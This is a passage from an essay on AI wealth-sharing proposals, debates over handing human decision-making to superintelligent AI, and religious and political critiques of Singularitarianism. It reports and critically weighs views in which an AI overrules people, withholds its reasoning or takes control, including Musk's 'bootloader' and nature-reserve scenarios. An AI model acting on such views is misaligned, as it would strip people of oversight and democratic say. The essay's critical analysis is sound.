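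Governments could compel companies to share. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the paper also proposed safety nets that would start automatically, and that Altman called it a starting point. In August, OpenAI announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it would fund 14 independent projects to develop such ideas, but none of this obliges it to put its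 own shares into a fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with yearly receipts of at least $200 million, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies would pay in shares instead of cash, and Newsday reports that any company that reached the threshold later would pay too.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. It also promises that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if they lose value. That is only partly reassuring, because the fund would own half of their stock, so its payments would probably shrink if the stock fell.

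The bill covers only Americans. If the fund divided the same $350 billion among eight billion people, each would get about $44. O'Keefe and colleagues considered global reach the main advantage of a windfall clause over most taxes, because a company can send money across borders without first persuading a political majority. So far, the plans that could force companies to pay would benefit only one country, so reaching everyone depends on companies' willingness to sign.

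### Having a say

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as only one meaning of democratising AI. Sanders also wants the public to share in decisions, and told reporters that people need "the ability to stand up and say no". The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, the seven members of his fund's commission, which could use the public's voting shares to block harmful decisions. This would give Americans an indirect say, although a president and Senate friendly to the companies could choose commissioners who never blocked anything.

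In a podcast interview in September 2026, Altman said he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had solved alignment because their model was "a nice guy". He then asked, in a passage Fortune reprinted, "aligned to whose values? What if different parts of humanity disagree?" Coherent extrapolated volition is one answer to the first question. Answering the second also requires someone to settle disagreements, and an AI company that chooses how to settle them has already made a political decision.

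In November the debate turned to whether people should keep making such decisions. On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

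Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sensible, but many small tasks can add up to government. An AI that assesses benefit claims, sets bail and plans a city's budget is only completing tasks, but together those tasks decide much of what happens to the city's residents. It matters whether residents can find out why the AI made a decision, appeal to someone and take the job away from it. It also matters whether the employees are predicting a handover, which is a claim about competition and convenience, or recommending one, which means deciding on behalf of billions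 of people outside Anthropic.

Two weeks before the Axios report, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that such views were common among the people she met after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction and suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to this arrangement.

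Her evidence is mostly conversations and essays, so it shows that these views exist but not how many people hold them. She also warns that people who build a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. But her objection applies even to a future in which everything goes well, everyone is rich and the AI is kind.

Yudkowsky thought his proposal avoided this problem because humanity would never turn its destiny over to "an external god". The AI would carry out people's own wishes, and once people were wise enough they could vote directly. Until then, the AI could overrule what they said they wanted. He wanted it to "shut up and help" without arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, because otherwise they might stop thinking for themselves. This counts everyone's values without giving anyone a say, and Teslo could fairly ask who would decide when people had become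 wise enough.

A vote alone would not be enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI so good at arguing that it could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. They suggest that people might need their own AI advisers before their consent could count. Votes could also lose their value if digital minds could vote, since one mind could make a million copies of itself before an election. Bostrom and colleagues also think events might move so fast that governments would have to make global rules much faster than they now negotiate treaties, which would leave less time to consult people.

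The order of decisions matters too. Yudkowsky chose to start with a collective system because it could later give each person control of their own life, while an individual system might never allow a change back. The same reasoning counts against handing control to AI early. People who keep control of AI can give it up later, but once they have, they can take it back only if the AI lets them.

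## Religious and political criticism of the movement

Teslo objected to handing the world to AI even if the AI would run it well. Other critics object to the movement itself, arguing that its beliefs are false, that people hold them for bad reasons, or that spreading them does harm. These charges need different evidence, because the head of an AI company might predict superintelligence only to raise money and still be right.

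### "The rapture for nerds"

The science journalist John Horgan made the best-known version of the religious charge in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008), published in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He admitted that at 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, he would love to believe that a singularity was near, but he concluded that the idea was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He called it "the rapture for nerds", a phrase he borrowed from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. It refers to the Christian belief that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

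Horgan's reasons came mainly from neuroscience. Some Singularitarians estimated the brain's computing power by counting the electrical pulses between its neurons. Horgan accepted that supercomputers would soon match their estimate, but pointed out that nobody knew the "neural code", the rules by which the brain turns pulses into perceptions and memories. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three pulses, so they mean the same thing if only the number of pulses matters, but can mean different things if timing matters too.

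Scientific American's updated version of the article, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, includes a thought experiment by the biologist Steven Rose. A machine records everything that happens in Rose's brain while he watches a red bus. Rose thinks scientists could not work out what he was feeling from the recording unless they also knew his whole life history, because his reaction depends partly on a bus that almost ran him over when he was a child. Horgan inferred that a mind is too complex for anyone to extract from a brain and move to a computer.

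He therefore thought that the evidence for a singularity was poor and that a longing for transcendence explained the belief better. His argument holds against uploading but is much weaker against superintelligence, which doesn't require copying a brain. In 2008 he reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had admitted computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Within about five years, neural networks had learned to do this from examples, even though the neural code was still a mystery.

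### Comparing the singularity with the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more carefully. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular books about AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares texts such as the Book of Revelation with the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, roughly as follows:

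| Question | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world? | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What will put it right? | God, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| What comes next? | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| What bodies will people have? | Glorified, angelic ones | Robotic or virtual ones |
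| What happens to the dead? | God raises them | Computers recreate their personalities |
| Could it fail to happen? | No, God has planned it | No, progress leads there inevitably |

Moravec and Kurzweil fit the pattern closely, and Kurzweil was open about it. Geraci points out that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. Some other people who expected a singularity fit the pattern less well. Vinge thought a singularity might kill everyone, and he promised no paradise. Yudkowsky did hope for endless life, but his Ultratechnology principle, which excluded magic and fate, was an early answer to the charge that the movement was religious.

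Geraci also thinks the wish to upload minds grew out of the apocalyptic tradition. A resemblance between the two can't establish that, because people who had never heard of the Book of Revelation also wanted to escape death. China's first emperor, for example, sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion affects how people think about machines. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In this tradition, robots can be part of the sacred world without people leaving their bodies to join it. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci calls the research on Japan only a first step.

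Geraci is concerned that religious ideas were influencing public decisions without open debate, though he doesn't conclude that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are false. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with helping to persuade Congress to double the spending. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. But he promoted the survey on robotics websites, so it probably attracted the keenest readers. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, Moravec's old workplace, many people told him they had never discussed such ideas.

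Geraci also classifies transhumanism as a religious movement, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that a debate about animal rights might meet part of it. That transhumanism is a religion in this sense is therefore little evidence about whether its members reason badly.

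### What the comparison can show

Kurzweil replies that people doubt him because they expect progress to be linear, when the data show that it is exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he insists that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding rather than faith. This is a fair answer where he has data, such as computer prices, which anyone can check. But price data can't show that superintelligent machines will be kind, or that a simulation of a dead person would be that person.

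A forecast can sound religious and still be true. In 1940, a prediction that a single weapon would destroy a city with fire from the sky would have sounded like the story of Sodom in the Book of Genesis, but an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima five years later.

The comparison is more useful for deciding how much to trust believers' opinions. Suppose you put the chance of a singularity this century at 20%, and a clever engineer tells you she expects one. If engineers like her had a 60% chance of believing in it when it was coming and a 10% chance when it wasn't, her opinion should raise your estimate to 60%. Now suppose they want to live forever so badly that they would have a 50% chance of believing in it even when it wasn't coming. Her opinion should raise your estimate only to about 23%. The wish makes her opinion almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't affect the value of any data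 she can show you.

Forecasters influenced by such a wish might tend to choose dates just early enough for them to benefit. Horgan noted that Kurzweil had adopted an anti-ageing regimen in order to "live long enough to live forever". In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared forecasts of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. They did find that more than a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away, which raises a separate doubt about the forecasts.

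The sociologist James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, took the religious comparison seriously. His *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008) compares modern hopes and fears about technology with different types of millennialism, the belief that a sudden transformation will bring a perfect age. Hughes argues that each type has characteristic biases, which can make people overestimate or underestimate a catastrophe, or become fatalistic about it.

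Premillennialist Christians expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and puts it right, so they may see little point in trying to improve it. Postmillennialists think people must build a good society before he returns, so they have more reason to act but may exaggerate what their own movement can achieve. Yudkowsky's early programme resembled postmillennialism, especially in his hope that one small team could end death and war. Worley came closer to premillennialism when he wrote that the singularity would happen whether people cared or not, although he still wanted them to make it safe.

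A recent psychological study supports part of this argument. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people's beliefs about how the world will end predict how they respond to threats such as climate change and AI. People who thought that divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. If the same is true of Singularitarians, their beliefs about whether people can change the outcome matter more than their hope for paradise. But the study covered Americans in general, and the correlation it found may have other causes.

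Hughes wanted to help people remove these biases from their estimates of risk, not give them a reason to ignore the risks. His approach is more useful than Horgan's conclusion because forecasters can use it to decide what to check.

The comparison to apocalyptic religion becomes less useful when critics apply it to every strong opinion about AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends it from dreams of a technological paradise to fears of AI doom. Apocalyptic religion contains both, but a comparison that covers both can't explain why Yudkowsky moved from one to the other. Critics still have to answer the reasons he gave for changing his mind.

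Horgan dislikes Singularitarianism because he thinks it is a religion, whereas the Vatican objects to anyone worshipping AI instead of God. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, warns that putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry, and that people who do this end up worshipping humanity itself. Some believers welcome the resemblance to religion. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, recommended Hughes's essay as excellent in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008).

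### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known political criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* sets out to explain why so many companies want to build AGI, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute. Their answer is a "bundle" of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

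- Transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, which hopes that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong.
- Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, which treats improving the distant future as a moral priority.

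The argument of Gebru and Torres has five main steps:

1. The bundle descends from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.
2. Many of the same people created, led or paid for several of the seven movements.
3. These movements share values, including a belief in ranking minds by intelligence and a hope for a technological utopia. They also retain some of the eugenicists' prejudices.
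4. These people and values drive the race to build AGI.
5. The race already harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability.

They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, instead of trying to build a system that can do everything.

Good historical evidence supports the first step. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society.

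But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true or good. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers now use his statistics to detect discrimination. The history matters if the old values have survived, and Yudkowsky's *Principles* contains evidence for and against that. Eugenicists wanted to prevent some people from having descendants, whereas he wanted everyone to share in the singularity. However, he also called intelligence "the essence of morality", which makes it easy to treat people with less of it as worth less, though he didn't draw that conclusion.

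Gebru and Torres have more direct evidence of prejudice in Bostrom's case. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email in 2023. In a 2002 paper he listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children, among possible threats to civilisation, though he thought they would work so slowly that technology would make them irrelevant first. This is evidence about an influential founder, but critics would need much more to show that the same prejudices guide thousands of engineers in 2026.

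The movements do overlap. Yudkowsky was active among the Extropians, led the early Singularitarians and helped to start the rationalist movement. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his *Astronomical Waste* became an important text for longtermists. This overlap shows how ideas spread between groups, but not that everyone in each group accepts them all. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

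### Does the bundle hold together?

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label explains anything. Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already attacked it from the left in a 2023 essay, comparing the idea to a conspiracy theory. They pointed out that socialists have their own long tradition of hoping that technology will free people from work, disease and death, and they didn't want the left to abandon that hope to Silicon Valley libertarians.

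Members of the supposed bundle also disagree about the most important practical question, which is whether to restrict AI development. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, while effective accelerationists want no restrictions. Such a treaty would close down the companies' most important projects, so it would be strange to describe Yudkowsky's demand as an excuse for them to avoid accountability.

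Torres reasonably replies that these people disagree about how to reach the same future. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who takes the danger of AI seriously but argued that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually. The label therefore describes a common long-term hope fairly well, but it doesn't predict what someone wants governments to do next year.

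A person can share the movement's long-term hopes without its other beliefs. The programmer George Hotz says that he once read Yudkowsky and expected a sudden takeoff, but changed his mind when he had to manufacture hardware. In his post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he complains that people who expect a sudden takeoff forget about wrong parts, slow ships and the three months it takes to make a chip. He still thinks that machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, which is one of the movement's most controversial predictions, but he rejects the sudden takeoff that made it urgent.

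The claim of present harm doesn't depend on any of this history. Gebru helped produce some of the best evidence for it. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Those programs had a narrow, defined task, so avoiding AGI would not have prevented the problem, but the narrow task made the problem easy to measure. The strongest part of Gebru and Torres's case for defined tasks is that nobody can list every test needed for a system that is supposed to do everything.

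It is harder to show that the ideology caused the harm. Companies also build general models because customers will pay for them, and would probably continue even if their executives lost interest in the singularity.

### Who gains if superintelligence seems inevitable?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in what predictions of superintelligence do than in whether they are true. In December 2025 O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, described a "manufacture of inevitability". In outline, it works like this:

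1. Company leaders repeat that AGI is coming, usually within five to 20 years. That is soon enough to justify huge investments but late enough to postpone accountability.
2. They warn that it could be catastrophic and present themselves as the people responsible enough to build it.
3. Each company points to less careful rivals, so going faster seems to be the safe choice.
4. Money and researchers move into AGI, and other kinds of AI get less of both.
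5. The prediction becomes more likely to come true because people acted on it.

This criticism could be right even if superintelligence arrives when predicted. Suppose that three companies would each prefer to stop, but each continues because it believes the other two will. Each is then right about its rivals, partly because the same belief led those rivals to continue.

O'Sullivan's main example of where power lies is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned and most of the board left. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that profit mattered more than saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that the board could not control the company, but weaker evidence about motives, since some employees may have thought OpenAI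 would serve humanity better under Altman.

He also argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms, such as algorithms that set the pace of warehouse work and the trauma content moderators suffer from the material they review. As evidence, he cites an American executive order whose strongest obligations applied to very large models, but President Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but didn't make them worry less about immediate harms. This counts against the claim that the public is distracted, though governments with limited staff and money might still neglect present problems.

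His history also has weak points. He credits von Neumann with the idea that machines could rapidly improve their own design, which isn't in Ulam's account. He is right that since the mid-twentieth century people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. But the fact that past forecasts were too early can't show that the next one will be too, and in 2026 some of the most closely watched forecasts moved to earlier dates.

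The criticism applies most clearly to people who treat superintelligence as unstoppable, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk. It applies less well to supporters of a treaty, who insist that governments can stop its development. O'Sullivan's suggestions include making developers demonstrate safety before release and limiting the most dangerous AI research by international agreement. Many of the people he criticises for talking about extinction also want these measures.

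Unlike other critics, he accepts that abstract work on superintelligence helped clarify questions of control and long-term risk, and he doesn't deny that such a system might arrive. He mainly demands that the public decide what kinds of AI to build, which people can support whether they expect AGI in 2027 or never.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In October 2026 Musk gave the movement's critics new evidence when he wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The "biological bootloader" is humanity, by analogy with the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control to it.

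The new post seemed to treat the idea as an ambition, but he had earlier used the same metaphor as a warning. In 2014 he said he hoped that people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, and added that this was unfortunately looking more likely, according to a Spanish translation in Alvy (2015), *Superinteligencias futuras*.

Torres cites the post as an example of stories in which machines replace humanity, and reports that many people read it that way. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying and wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works for Musk's rival OpenAI, also thought Musk meant that people were building a successor species.

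Others read Musk's sentence more mildly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a "reframed" version of the old warning and notes that Musk was still emphasising AI's risks. His sentence can mean that if people turn out to be a bootloader, sending intelligence to the stars would at least be worthwhile. He doesn't say in it that people should die out, but in his metaphor they have no further role once the machine is running.

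In an interview broadcast two weeks later, according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk said he thought people could not realistically keep control of a superintelligence far beyond them. He expected it to treat them roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He wanted developers to make AI curious and committed to the truth, so that it would find human civilisation too interesting to destroy.

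This is more consistent with a future in which people survive without power than with one in which machines replace them. It still falls far short of the Singularitarian promise that everyone could share in the singularity. It also depends on an AI's curiosity leading it to protect people, but curiosity may also lead to harm, as when a scientist dissects an animal to study it.

Whatever Musk meant, Torres argues more broadly that supporters of an AI-run utopia have barely considered how billions of people would react to the handover, and thinks it could lead to war. Torres presents this as a prediction rather than a recommendation, and supports opposing such plans only through debate and persuasion. The claim that almost nobody wants a superintelligence to take over is too strong without a worldwide poll. But a transition could turn violent even if only a minority resisted it, and an AI designed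 to be kind would then have to decide what to do about them.
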